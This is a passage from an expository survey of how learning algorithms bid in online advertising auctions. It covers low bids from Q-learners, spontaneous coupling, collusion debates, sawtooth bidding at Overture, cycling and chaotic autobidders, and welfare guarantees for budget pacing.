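One learner, A, eventually discovers through random bids that a higher bid earns more, and it moves to, say, 0.40. Its rival, B, then loses every auction. B's estimate of what 0.20 earns falls until some other bid looks better, and B starts trying alternatives. Under first-price rules, A earns 0.60 per auction at 0.40 but would earn 0.75 at 0.25, so its experiments lead it to lower its bid towards B's. The two are therefore likely to meet again at a low bid. Under second-price rules, A pays B's bid whether it bids 0.40 or 0.95, so it has no reason to bid less. B can win only by raising its bid, and the bids end up at 0.95.

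The two learners can change their bids again after meeting at the same one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bid's estimate settles at about 100 times its average profit, so it settles near 40 for a shared bid of 0.20 and near 35 for a shared bid of 0.30. If the learners meet at 0.30, their estimates for that bid fall towards 35. A's estimate for 0.20 is still close to 40 because A has not updated it since moving away from that bid. B's estimate for 0.20 fell while B was losing, but only until another bid looked better. Both learners therefore tend to return to 0.20 and meet there again.

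Random bids are slow to break up a low shared bid. Suppose a learner bidding 0.20 values that bid at 40 and a bid of 0.25 at 37.5. Each time it tries 0.25 and wins, its estimate for 0.25 moves 5% of the way towards 40.35, so it takes about 40 tries to pass 40. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept random bidding at a constant 0.1%, a learner tried each bid at random about once every 19,000 auctions. At that rate, 40 tries would take more than 750,000 auctions.

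Another possible explanation is that the second-price auction is easier to learn, since truthful bidding is best whatever the rival does. Further simulations tested this with auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid and the loser's. No bid in these auctions is best against every rival bid, yet the learners always reached the competitive bid when nearly all the weight was on the loser's bid. They reached it less often as the weight shifted to the winner's bid.

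First-price auctions have fewer profitable deviations for random bids to find, but this did not explain the gap between the two formats. Limiting random bids to one step above or below the current best bid removed that difference and hardly changed the results. The starting point did not explain the gap either. When learners started at a shared bid of 0.40 and experimented enough, the second-price pair's bids climbed to 0.95 while the first-price pair's stayed low.

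Banchio and Skrzypacz also biased the learners towards low bids by making them sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the best. Second-price bids then also ended below the competitive level. This shows that such a bias is enough to keep bids low. It is weaker evidence that the same bias lowers bids in the ordinary first-price runs, for which the researchers describe their step-by-step account as an intuition built from simulations and simpler models.

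### More bidders, outside bids and reserve prices

The two learners would earn most by both bidding 0.05 and splitting the wins, but they rarely settle there. Early on, while bids are still scattered, 0.05 almost never wins, so the learners' estimates of its value fall. Banchio and Skrzypacz confirmed this by adding bids between −0.3 and 0, which can never win and so amount to sitting out. With these bids available, 0.05 wins almost 30% of the time against a rival choosing at random, and the learners settled on the lowest winning bids more often.

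A reserve price, the lowest bid a seller accepts, helps the seller less than one might hope. With a reserve of 0.20, the first-price bids had much the same distribution as before, but cut off below 0.20. Bidding below the reserve lets the learners sit out, which helps them find the lowest bid still allowed.

Adding a third learner made low first-price bids less common, and some runs ended with bids of 0.95. When the learners gave more weight to future profit, with a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the runs no longer clustered at 0.95, though the average bid was still higher than with two learners.

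To imitate the variety of bidders on an advertising exchange, the researchers also added an outside bid drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two perfectly colluding bidders would then bid 0.50 and make a joint profit of 0.25 per auction. The learners mostly ended at 0.60 or 0.65, where their joint profit is still about 0.24 or 0.23, compared with 0.05 if both bid 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz nevertheless describe the gains from collusion as significantly reduced. The seller gets 0.60 or 0.65 for each item the pair wins at those bids.

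Unequal values made little difference. With values of 1 and 0.83, first-price bids stayed low and second-price bids gathered around 0.83.

### How independent learners fall into step

Two learners' bids can move up and down together even though neither learner ever sees the other's bids. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain this with a simpler game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each have $2 and decide simultaneously whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only Alice invests, she gets $1.80 and Bob gets $3.80, including the $2 he kept. Each does better by keeping the money whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that neither invests.

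Two Q-learners without memory now play for Alice and Bob, each choosing at random 10% of the time. While both invest, each learner's estimate for investing stays high. Occasionally Alice's learner randomly keeps its money and earns $3.80, so its estimate for keeping slowly rises until it overtakes the one for investing. Alice's learner then keeps its money in nearly every round. Bob's learner now earns $1.80 for investing, so its estimate for investing drops and it starts keeping its money too.

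Both learners now earn $2 a round, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they update them in nearly every round. They seldom invest, so their estimates for investing hardly change and still reflect the time when both were investing. Before long, investing looks better to both, and they return to it almost together.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners experiment independently, but each one's payoff depends on what both do, so their errors become correlated. Bob's learner stops investing because its payoff from investing has dropped, and it would do the same if the payoff had dropped for any other reason. This is not punishment, because Bob's learner has no record of what Alice's learner did and no rule for responding to it.

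They also calculate how much experimenting it takes to break the cycle, by treating learning as a smooth process in which both learners start with the same estimates. The learners always end up keeping their money if the share of random choices is at least

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*).

This is 18% when *g* is 1.2 and 67% when *g* is 1.8, while researchers usually set the share at 10% or less. When *g* is 1.8 and the share is 10%, then depending on their starting estimates, the learners can settle into a state where they prefer to invest about 99% of the time. Simulations that drop the assumption of equal starting estimates show similar cycles.

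The trap arises because a learner updates its estimates for common actions faster than its estimates for rare ones. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners which update all their estimates at the same speed find the dominant strategy, as long as their rivals keep trying every action now and then. The mean-based learners that reach competitive prices update this way, because they score every bid in every auction by what it would have earned. A seller can make the same kind of learning possible by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

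Coupling can also occur under second-price rules. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, two advertisers compete for ads on three search keywords, which are their two brand names and a neutral term. Each advertiser's ad draws the most clicks on its own brand name and the fewest on its rival's. The learners choose only which keywords to bid on, and always bid their true value on those they choose. Bidding on all three is the dominant strategy, and both advertisers learned it in more than half of the 50 runs. In 18 runs, though, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name. Splitting the market this way earns each of them 0.6 per round on average, compared with 0.3 if both bid on all three.

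### Collusion or failed learning?

Calvano and colleagues hold that high prices alone do not prove that learners are colluding, because collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. A later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), calls high prices "spurious" when learners reach them where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) applies the same label to Q-learning sellers that lock in high prices because they never learn what undercutting is worth. The low bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz report are spurious in this sense, because a learner could profit at once by bidding one step more, and its rival has no strategy for deterring it.

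Banchio and Mantegazza still call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion because its results look the same as those of a market where firms punish each other but observe each other imperfectly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, but warns that not all high prices set by algorithms are collusion in the strict sense. The label matters in law because competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, but the seller loses the same revenue either way.

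The objection is stronger as a prediction that low bids will not last. Calvano and colleagues argue that companies would soon drop a program that grossly failed to optimize. But a company that switched to the textbook strategy could end up worse off. In the investment game, a program that always kept its money would earn about $3.80 a round until the rival adapted and about $2 afterwards, while two coupled learners each earn close to $3.60. A cleverer program might exploit the rival's slow learning for longer, but Banchio and Mantegazza leave open how much it could gain.

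Even the sellers that seemed to punish each other may not have been doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners. Prices were again high, and a forced one-round price cut was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched learning off and examined the learned strategies. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

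They also computed the most profitable response to each seller's strategy, holding that strategy fixed and allowing any number of price changes. This response would have raised profit by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs of sellers trained until their strategies were stable. On this evidence, prices stay high mainly because the learners never try the more profitable plans.

Calvano and colleagues considered whether prices were simply returning to their usual level. They argued against this because a small forced price cut led both sellers to cut further before prices recovered. The response to price increases weakens that argument, although sellers following a strict rule could punish any departure from the usual price, including a rise.

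High prices also depended on which sellers played each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs, with learning still off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched sellers that kept learning, and the sellers' high profits collapsed and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. If bidders behave like these sellers, low bids are most likely to last where the same few programs meet repeatedly, such as a handful of travel agencies competing for one hotel-booking slot. They should be harder to sustain on an exchange where rivals change from one impression to the next. Both experiments used Q-learning, though, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that companies commonly use it to set prices.

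## The case that bidding need not settle at all

In both the case for competitive prices and the case for low prices, bids settle, or at least stay near some level. In some auctions, though, whatever the two bids are, at least one bidder would gain by changing its own, and the bids cycle. In others, there is a pair of bids that neither bidder would gain by changing alone, but simple bidding programs circle it or move away from it.

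### A climb that keeps restarting

Suppose again that two bidders compete in a first-price auction for two advertising slots, the lower of which draws half as many clicks as the upper. Each bidder values a click at 1. The higher bidder gets the upper slot, and each bidder pays its own bid for every click. If the upper slot's clicks count as 1, a bidder there earns 1 minus its bid. A bidder in the lower slot earns half as much for the same bid, so it does best to bid 0 and earn 0.50.

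If bids move in steps of 0.05, a bidder facing a rival at 0.20 can take the upper slot by bidding 0.25. It then earns 0.75, more than the 0.50 it would get from the lower slot with a bid of 0. The rival does better by going to 0.30, and the two keep overtaking each other until one reaches 0.50. Bidding 0.55 would earn the other only 0.45, so it drops to 0 and earns 0.50 from the lower slot. The bidder at 0.50 can now hold the upper slot with a bid of 0.05 and earn 0.95, so it lowers its bid too. Its rival then overtakes it at 0.10, and the climb starts again.

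In a single-item auction the loser earns nothing, so bidders abandon low bids one after another and don't return to them. Here the loser still gets half the clicks, so a bid of 0 is still worth making.

In any equilibrium of this auction, both bidders choose their bids at random. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that each bids below *x* with probability *x*/(1 − *x*), for *x* between 0 and 0.50. Against such a rival, a bid of *x* wins the upper slot with that probability and the lower slot otherwise, so the bidder expects ½ · 1/(1 − *x*) clicks and earns 1 − *x* on each. The expected payoff is therefore 0.50 whatever *x* is, so neither bidder can gain by changing.

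The learners in their simulation of this auction make each bid about as often as this formula predicts. But their bids rise and fall almost in step rather than independently, so each learner gets about three quarters of a full slot's clicks on average and earns 0.52, slightly more than in equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan have no proof that the learners must end up in this pattern.

The cycle costs the seller little as long as both advertisers report their true values to their programs. But Kolumbus and Nisan calculate that one advertiser gains by declaring the highest value it can, and that the other's best response is to declare about 0.54. The advertisers then keep 89% of the total value and the seller gets 11%, compared with 31% when both are truthful. Each advertiser would rather be the one declaring the high value, but if both do, both lose money.

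### The sawtooth at Overture

Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, generally charged advertisers what they bid. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied every bid in 1,000 of Overture's busiest keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Some advertisers used the company's bidding program, which raised their bids a cent at a time to win the highest slot they could afford and cut them whenever a lower bid would hold the same slot.

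When two such programs competed, their bids formed a sawtooth pattern. On one keyword on 18 July 2002, the two leading bids climbed together until one advertiser reached its maximum. Its program then cut its bid to one cent above the third-highest bid, the other program dropped its bid to one cent above that, and the climb resumed. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern on most keywords and at most times. These programs followed a fixed rule rather than learning, so the data show that real bidders cycle under these auction rules, but not how learning agents would behave.

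The cycling hurt efficiency, because the advertiser who valued the top slot most held it only about half the time. The effect on revenue is less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value and calculated what a truthful VCG auction would have collected. It would have collected about a third less than Overture did on the average keyword, but about 7% more on popular keywords, which averaged at least ten bidders.

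They consider the popular keywords the better guide, since keywords attract more bidders over time. They also treat the estimates as lower bounds, because an advertiser's true value may be above its highest bid. But the calculation assumes that advertisers bid truthfully under VCG, and the learners in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price simulations did not bid truthfully.

By 2005, Google and Yahoo had both moved to rules based on the second-price auction. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search phrases about every seven minutes for twelve days, and the median ad held its place for 14 minutes on each site. On Google, two websites kept replacing each other at the top for "arthritis". One always regained the top place by the next reading, while the other took up to 16 hours, which suggests that a fast program was competing with a slow one or a person. But the travel site Travelocity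 held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo for all twelve days. The researchers could see only rankings, not bids, so technical causes may explain some of the changes.

### Autobidders that steer by a target

An autobidder with a limit of $20 per sale, which is a kind of target for return on spending, can value each impression at $20 times the chance that it leads to a sale. The autobidder meets the target if its total payments are no more than the total value of the impressions it wins.

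*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four second-price auctions. An autobidder values the impressions at 3, 5, 7 and 6, and the highest rival bids are 2, 5, 8 and 12. If it bids its values, it wins the first two auctions, assuming it wins the tie in the second, and pays 7 for a value of 8. If it multiplies all its bids by 7/6, it also wins the third and pays 15 for a value of 15. This nearly doubles the value it wins and still meets the target exactly.

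Many autobidders work this way, with a single multiplier that scales every bid. When the program is doing better than its target, it raises the multiplier to win more. When it is overpaying, it lowers the multiplier. Paes Leme and colleagues write this as

d*m*ᵢ/d*t* = *U*ᵢ(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

where *m*ᵢ is bidder *i*'s multiplier and *U*ᵢ is its slack, the value it is currently winning minus what it is paying. The slack depends on everyone's multipliers, because rivals' bids set the prices.

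An advertiser can be satisfied with this rule even if its bids never settle. By the equation, the slack a program accumulates over a period equals the change in its multiplier. If the multiplier stays between 0 and some ceiling *B*, the average slack after time *T* is at most *B*/*T* in either direction, so the program meets its target in the long run.

Suppose two autobidders compete for two impressions, each valuing its favourite at 2 and the other at 1. If both multipliers are 2, each wins its favourite and pays its rival's bid of 2, so neither has any slack. But this balance is unstable. If A's multiplier rises slightly, B pays more than 2 for something worth 2 and lowers its multiplier. A's favourite then gets cheaper, so A raises its multiplier further. A ends up with both impressions, paying 3 for a total value of 3. If B has the early advantage, B ends up with both. The market therefore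 has two stable states, and which one it reaches depends on the starting point.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always settle if each impression is a tiny part of the total and the multipliers stay bounded. The two multipliers trace a path on a plane. The path cannot cross itself, so in the long run it can do little except settle or approach a loop. Raising a multiplier above 1 adds only impressions that cost more than they are worth, which reduces the bidder's own slack. As a result, any area on the plane shrinks over time. The area inside a permanent loop would have to stay the same, so no such loop can exist.

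With three bidders the guarantee fails. In one example, A's second choice is B's favourite, B's second choice is C's favourite, and C's second choice is A's favourite. Each bidder usually wins its favourite, at a price set by the bidder that ranks it second. When A raises its multiplier, B's price rises and B cuts back. C's price then falls, so C raises its multiplier, which raises A's price and makes A cut back. The same sequence then repeats with the directions reversed. In simulations with values that varied around 2 and 1, runs from several random starting points all ended in the same fixed cycle of multipliers.

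Larger rings with an even number of bidders have two stable states, in which high and low multipliers alternate around the ring. In an odd ring, high and low multipliers can't alternate all the way around, and the multipliers keep cycling. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked three rings of three, the multipliers cycled at two frequencies whose ratio is irrational, so their path came close to repeating but never did. They also prove that autobidders can reproduce any linear system of differential equations and any circuit of logic gates.

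These markets are artificial, but the ring is not far-fetched, since it needs only three advertisers with overlapping interests. Noise can't be causing the cycles, because the model gives every bidder perfect forecasts and the same impressions in every period.

Whether bidding settles depends partly on the payment rule. If winners pay their own bids, a bidder with a multiplier above 1 pays more than value for every impression it wins, so its multiplier falls. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that all multipliers then settle at 1, whatever the market's structure. In a market of two linked rings, they also tested charging winners a mix of their own bid and the second-highest bid, and the cycling stopped once the weight on the second-highest bid fell below about 0.85. The first-price rule therefore prevents cycling among autobidders with a return target, even though it causes cycling among profit-seeking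 bidders for two slots. The result for autobidders depends on their using a single multiplier, which may not be their best strategy in a first-price auction.

### From cycles to chaos

Chaotic systems are harder to predict than cycles. Their paths stay within bounds but never repeat, and two paths that start almost together soon diverge. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidders in second-price auctions can imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for chaotic behavior.

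The construction uses three autobidders whose multipliers represent the circuit's three changing quantities. An increase in some of these quantities raises others, but a higher multiplier in an auction mostly lowers rivals' multipliers by raising their prices. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore give each of the three bidders a partner whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the bidder's own. When a bidder's multiplier rises, its partner's falls, which lowers the price for any bidder whose price the partner sets, and that bidder's multiplier rises too. For the circuit's one irregular component, they add many small impressions with reserve prices chosen to make the slack change in the required way.

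They prove that such a market can match the circuit's equations as closely as one likes. This does not guarantee that the market will follow the same paths as the circuit, so they tested numerically whether the market itself is chaotic. Small differences between paths grew at a rate of about 0.14, doubling roughly every five units of time. A geometric condition from an earlier computer-assisted proof about the circuit also appeared to hold, but only when the partners reacted very fast.

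This market is very unlikely to arise by chance, because its designers chose the values and reserve prices to reproduce Chua's circuit, but the chaos is fairly robust. The multipliers always stay above 1, as a sensible autobidder's would, and they move continuously, so the chaos does not come from programs overshooting. The circuit also stays chaotic over a broad range of component values, so a slightly different market should behave the same way.

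Real programs change their bids at intervals, and then much simpler markets can be chaotic. Take the two autobidders with values of 2 and 1 again, and start them at the same multiplier *m*. Each pays *m* for its favourite, so its slack is 2 − *m*. Under one standard update rule, the next multiplier is

*m* · *e*^(η(2 − *m*))

where η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the program reacts. With η at 0.9, the multipliers settle at 2. With η at about 1.10 they can alternate between 1 and 3 for ever. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the rule is chaotic when η is at least 1.61. They do this by finding a multiplier that returns to itself after exactly three steps, which a 1975 theorem by Li and Yorke shows to be enough.

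Another of their examples has a single autobidder facing many small impressions, each worth the same per unit, with reserve prices at every level from 0 upwards. With a multiplier of *m*, it wins a total value of *m* and pays *m*²/2, so its slack is *m* − *m*²/2, which is zero at the resting point of 2. If the autobidder adds η times the slack to its multiplier in each round and η is 3, the next multiplier is 4*m* − 1.5*m*². This is a rescaled version of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. The table shows two runs whose starting multipliers differ by a thousandth.

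| Round | Start at 1.000 | Start at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.001 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| 4 | 2.161 | 2.174 |
| 6 | 2.526 | 2.554 |
| 8 | 1.706 | 1.447 |
| 10 | 0.769 | 0.077 |
| 12 | 1.567 | 1.059 |

After six rounds the runs are still close, but after ten rounds one program bids ten times as much as the other. Forecasting the twentieth round would require knowing the starting multiplier to about one part in a million.

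Chaos can also waste value. In the long run this autobidder wins about 1.33 in value per round on average, compared with 2 at the resting point, and the seller's revenue falls by the same amount. But in the market with two autobidders and two impressions, Anagnostides and colleagues found that average value and revenue were the same under chaos as at rest.

The examples with discrete steps use natural markets but less natural bidding programs. With a learning rate of 3, a slack of 0.5 moves the multiplier by 1.5, and an engineer who saw bids swing like this would presumably lower the rate. With the learning rate η at 1.5, the single autobidder settles at a multiplier of 2. The proof for two autobidders also needs them to start at the same multiplier, and the balance between them breaks easily if they don't.

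Setting a floor of 1 on the multipliers also removes much of the trouble, because the bids become predictable even though they still do not settle. A multiplier below 1 never helps in a second-price auction, because the program passes up impressions that cost less than they are worth. Anagnostides and colleagues report that if the two programs never go below 1, their multipliers end up alternating between two values. With this floor, both runs in the table would soon alternate between 1 and 2.5.

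### Why no learning rule is safe in every game

There is a limit to what a better algorithm can guarantee. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule is certain to reach the Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game has only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player can use its own payoffs and see how everyone is currently playing, but doesn't know the other players' payoffs. Nearly every bidding program is uncoupled, since an advertiser doesn't know what a click is worth to its rivals.

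One proof uses three players in a ring. Each picks one of two options and gains by picking differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal odds. Suppose players 2 and 3 choose with equal odds while player 1 leans towards one option. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, this would be the equilibrium, and a learning rule that always finds the equilibrium would have to leave player 1's odds unchanged. Player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs, so the rule must also leave its odds unchanged in the original game.

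The same is true of the other two players, so no player corrects its own departure from the equilibrium. The rates at which small departures grow or shrink therefore add up to zero, so the departures cannot all shrink. Hart and Mas-Colell show that at least one kind of departure grows.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rules that react only to the current state of play. It shows that no such rule can guarantee reaching equilibrium in every game, but it leaves open what happens in any particular auction. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that some families of games do have uncoupled rules that always reach equilibrium, including games that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. The convergence theorems for single-item auctions use similar reasoning. Uncoupled rules can also guarantee reaching correlated equilibria, a looser condition that allows players'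 choices to vary together.

### Half the value without convergence

Defenders of autobidding can reply that a market does not have to settle to work tolerably well. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, prove this for autobidders that spread a fixed budget over many auctions. They point out that finding an equilibrium among such bidders is PPAD-hard in second-price auctions. Nobody knows a fast method for the large class of problems that one for this task would also solve, which includes finding Nash equilibria in general games, so it would be unwise to count on bidding programs to find an equilibrium.

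In their model, a program with a budget *B* for *T* auctions aims to spend *B*/*T* per auction. It bids its value divided by 1 + μ, where μ starts at 0. After each auction, μ rises if the program spent more than *B*/*T* and falls if it spent less, but never below 0. For example, a program with $100 for 1,000 auctions aims to spend 10 cents per auction. If it spends 50 cents in the first auction and its step size is 0.1, μ rises to 0.04 (0.1 × 0.40), and it bids about 96 cents if the next impression is worth $1.

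Gaitonde and colleagues measure the outcome by liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to its ability to pay. If an advertiser with a $100 budget wins impressions worth $150 to it, only $100 counts. If all bidders pace their budgets this way, the expected liquid welfare is at least half of what the best possible allocation would achieve, minus a term that becomes negligible over many auctions. The bound holds for first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions, whether or not bids settle.

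The proof compares lost value with revenue. Suppose an advertiser loses an impression that the best allocation would give it. If its μ was 0, it bid its full value, so the price was at least that high, and the seller collected at least as much as the advertiser lost. If its μ was above 0, it has been spending at about its target rate, so it already has close to all the liquid value its budget allows. The best possible liquid welfare is therefore at most about the liquid welfare achieved plus the seller's revenue. Revenue can't exceed liquid welfare, because no program pays more than its value or its budget, so the best possible liquid welfare is at most about twice the liquid welfare achieved.

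*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to advertisers with both a budget and a return target. Its algorithm keeps a separate multiplier for each limit, bids the lower of the two amounts they give, and updates both multipliers after every auction. It never breaks either limit. Liquid welfare was high in the simulations, including some where the multipliers had not settled by the end of the run. Neither theorem covers the exact update rules in the chaotic examples, although those rules are closely related to the ones the theorems cover.

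Aggarwal and colleagues report that the loss can also reach half when autobidders do settle. The bound applies to total liquid welfare, so it does not protect individual bidders. When two autobidders compete for two impressions, for example, the loser in either stable state gets nothing. The bound does not protect the seller either, because liquid welfare ignores payments. A lone bidder in a second-price auction with no reserve price wins every impression and pays nothing, yet liquid welfare is as high as it can be. Revenue matches liquid welfare only if every autobidder spends up to its limit. The bound also covers the whole run of auctions, so an advertiser's bids and spending may still swing widely from one day to the next.

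Both proofs also assume that every bidder runs the same kind of algorithm. Lucier and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the platform supplies the autobidders, as large advertising platforms do. The assumption is less plausible on a display exchange, where rival companies' software places the bids. Even if each company's software learned well, that would not be enough to restore the guarantee. Gaitonde and colleagues show that bidders with budgets can all have low regret and still achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible liquid welfare.

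## Which learning algorithms lead to which outcome

Most of the results, including the welfare guarantees for autobidders, assume that every bidder runs the same kind of algorithm. The convergence proofs assume mean-based learners, the experiments that ended in low bids used identical Q-learners, and the cycling autobidders all adjust their bids to meet a target. To judge which result fits a real market, one has to know which features of a learner produce it and whether real bidding programs have those features.

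### Learners that count later profits

Q-learners can keep prices in their favour because they take later profits into account, according to Nisan and Zerah. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1, both bid 0.20, and remember the previous auction. Each earns 0.40 on average. A bidder that moves to 0.25 earns 0.75 in that auction, but suppose its rival has learned to respond by bidding 0.95 from then on. Matching that bid earns an average of only 0.025 per auction. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at 0.20 is worth 40 in total and moving to 0.25 is worth about 3.2, so a Q-learner that has learned this stays at 0.20.

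A domination-avoiding learner can't do the same. As long as the rival bids 0.20, a bid of 0.25 earns more in every auction, so the learner drops 0.20 without accounting for the losses that follow. Domination-avoiding learners can have memory and still do this. Nisan and Zerah compare them to someone who fails the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists one sweet gets two later. They accept that "sufficiently clever" agents will pass the test and that their theorem does not cover such agents. A company that wants profit therefore has a reason to prefer the cleverer agents.

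Foresight of this kind does not explain the low first-price bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. Their learners had no memory, so the term for later profit in the Q-learning update, γ · max Q, was the same whatever they bid and could not favor a low bid over a high one. A high discount factor instead slowed learning.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that shares the item at a bid of 0.20 must win about 40 times at 0.25 before it prefers that bid. With a discount factor of 0.25, two wins are enough. The learner's estimates start at 0.533 for sharing the item at 0.20 and 0.500 for sharing it at 0.25, and each win at 0.25 moves the lower estimate 5% of the way towards 0.883.

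### Different settings and mixed opponents

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, tested how much the low bids depend on such settings. They used the same first-price auction as Banchio and Skrzypacz, ran each experiment 100 times, with 500,000 auctions per run, and measured revenue over the last 100,000. In equilibrium the seller would get between 0.90 and 0.95.

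Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids with the original settings. Cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 brought bids much closer to equilibrium. Holding the share of random bids at 2.5% made bids cycle, often returning to low levels. When the learners also started with estimates of zero instead of 100, they reached the equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues suggest that high starting estimates give the learners a built-in bias toward low bids, since low bids earn the most when they win. Revenue also rose when the two Q-learners had different settings.

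They then replaced one Q-learner with another kind of program. Their main example is Exp3, a no-regret method for bidders who see only the profit from the bid they made. Exp3 gives each bid a weight and mostly chooses bids in proportion to their weights. After each auction, it credits the bid it made with the profit divided by the probability of making that bid. If it bids 0.25 one time in a hundred and earns 0.75, it records a profit of 75. Over a hundred auctions that averages 0.75 per auction, as if it had seen what 0.25 would have earned in every auction. A Q-learner makes no such correction, which makes it vulnerable to spontaneous coupling.

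Two Exp3 learners reached the equilibrium quickly, and a Q-learner paired with an Exp3 learner reached it more slowly. Most other pairings also reached equilibrium, including those with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each bid from its current beliefs and makes the bid with the highest draw. The exceptions paired some Q-learners with either ε-greedy or UCB1, which favours bids it has rarely tried. These pairings could end with prices below the equilibrium.

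Convergence took thousands of auctions, which is not many for a large advertising network. Bichler and colleagues cite about 24 billion impressions a day for Google's. They also tested three Exp3 bidders whose values changed in every auction, with a separate learner for each of 21 possible values. These bidders had learned the equilibrium strategies after 10 million auctions.

The researchers argue that collusion that fails to appear in such a stable setting is unlikely to appear in a changing market. This argument is reasonable for coupling, which needs the same two programs to meet repeatedly. It is weaker for collusion by punishment, because none of these learners remembered past auctions and so none could have learned to punish an overbid.

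### Bidder numbers, patience and exploration

Changing one setting at a time can mislead if the settings interact, so Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features of a Q-learning market together. Each feature had two levels, such as two or four bidders, or a discount factor of 0 or 0.95. Every bidder valued the item at 1. Rawat ran each of 512 combinations twice, for 100,000 auctions per run, and compared average revenue at the two levels of each feature.

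Revenue in the last 1,000 auctions ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0. Going from two bidders to four raised it by 0.17 on average, the largest effect of any feature. Making bidders more patient, by raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95, lowered it by 0.09. Rawat's estimates imply that this drop was about 0.15 with two bidders and 0.03 with four. The drop was also larger in first-price auctions (0.13) than in second-price ones (0.05). The learning rate had hardly any effect, and neither did the choice between ε-greedy and a rule that favours better bids more smoothly.

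Rawat concludes that the number of competitors matters far more than how companies tune their algorithms. The evidence that the number of competitors matters is strong, but the discount factor is also a setting that companies tune, and its effect was about half as large as that of adding two bidders.

The starting estimates, which were crucial for Bichler and colleagues, had little effect on revenue here, probably because of how much the learners experimented. Rawat's learners began by bidding entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random bids over 90% of the run, which gave them time to correct bad starting estimates. The Q-learners with the original settings experimented far less.

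The same difference may explain why the two auction formats raised nearly equal revenue in Rawat's experiment, 0.819 under first-price rules and 0.813 under second-price rules. Half of the runs also used a discount factor of 0. The result is compatible with the low first-price bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz found with patient learners that rarely experiment, but it suggests that these bids depend on those settings.

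One of Rawat's results goes against the coupling explanation. Some learners updated only the bid they had made. Others updated every bid by what it would have earned, which should prevent coupling, yet their auctions raised less revenue. The estimated gap was about 0.03 in first-price auctions and 0.11 in second-price ones. Rawat does not look for the cause, but one possibility in second-price auctions is the scattered losing bids that Kolumbus and Nisan found.

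Rawat also tested contextual bandits, which estimate the profit from each bid using information about the current auction, such as a signal of the item's value. The values varied, and in equilibrium first-price and second-price auctions would have raised the same revenue. First-price auctions instead raised 19% less than second-price ones with LinUCB and 9% less with Thompson sampling. More exploration lowered revenue slightly under both methods, so it does not always prevent low bids, even though it breaks up coupling in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game.

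### What the learner can observe

Information has a different effect in search advertising. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, simulated up to five advertisers with different values per click, bidding for several slots under the generalized second-price and VCG rules. The bidding programs kept a memory of past auctions. Some were Q-learners, which learned only from their own rewards. Others used a neural network and had enough information about the auction rules to calculate what other bids would have earned.

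The generalized second-price auction has many equilibria, so Decarolis and colleagues had to choose one as a benchmark for judging whether bids are low. In the one they chose, no advertiser would prefer the slot above its own at the price that slot's occupant pays. In their example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots draw 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The advertiser with value 4 takes the second slot, pays 2.30 a click and earns 10 × 1.70 = 17. It bids 3.15, which is the price per click that the advertiser above it pays. At that price the top slot would also earn it 20 × 0.85 = 17, so it has no reason to prefer the top slot.

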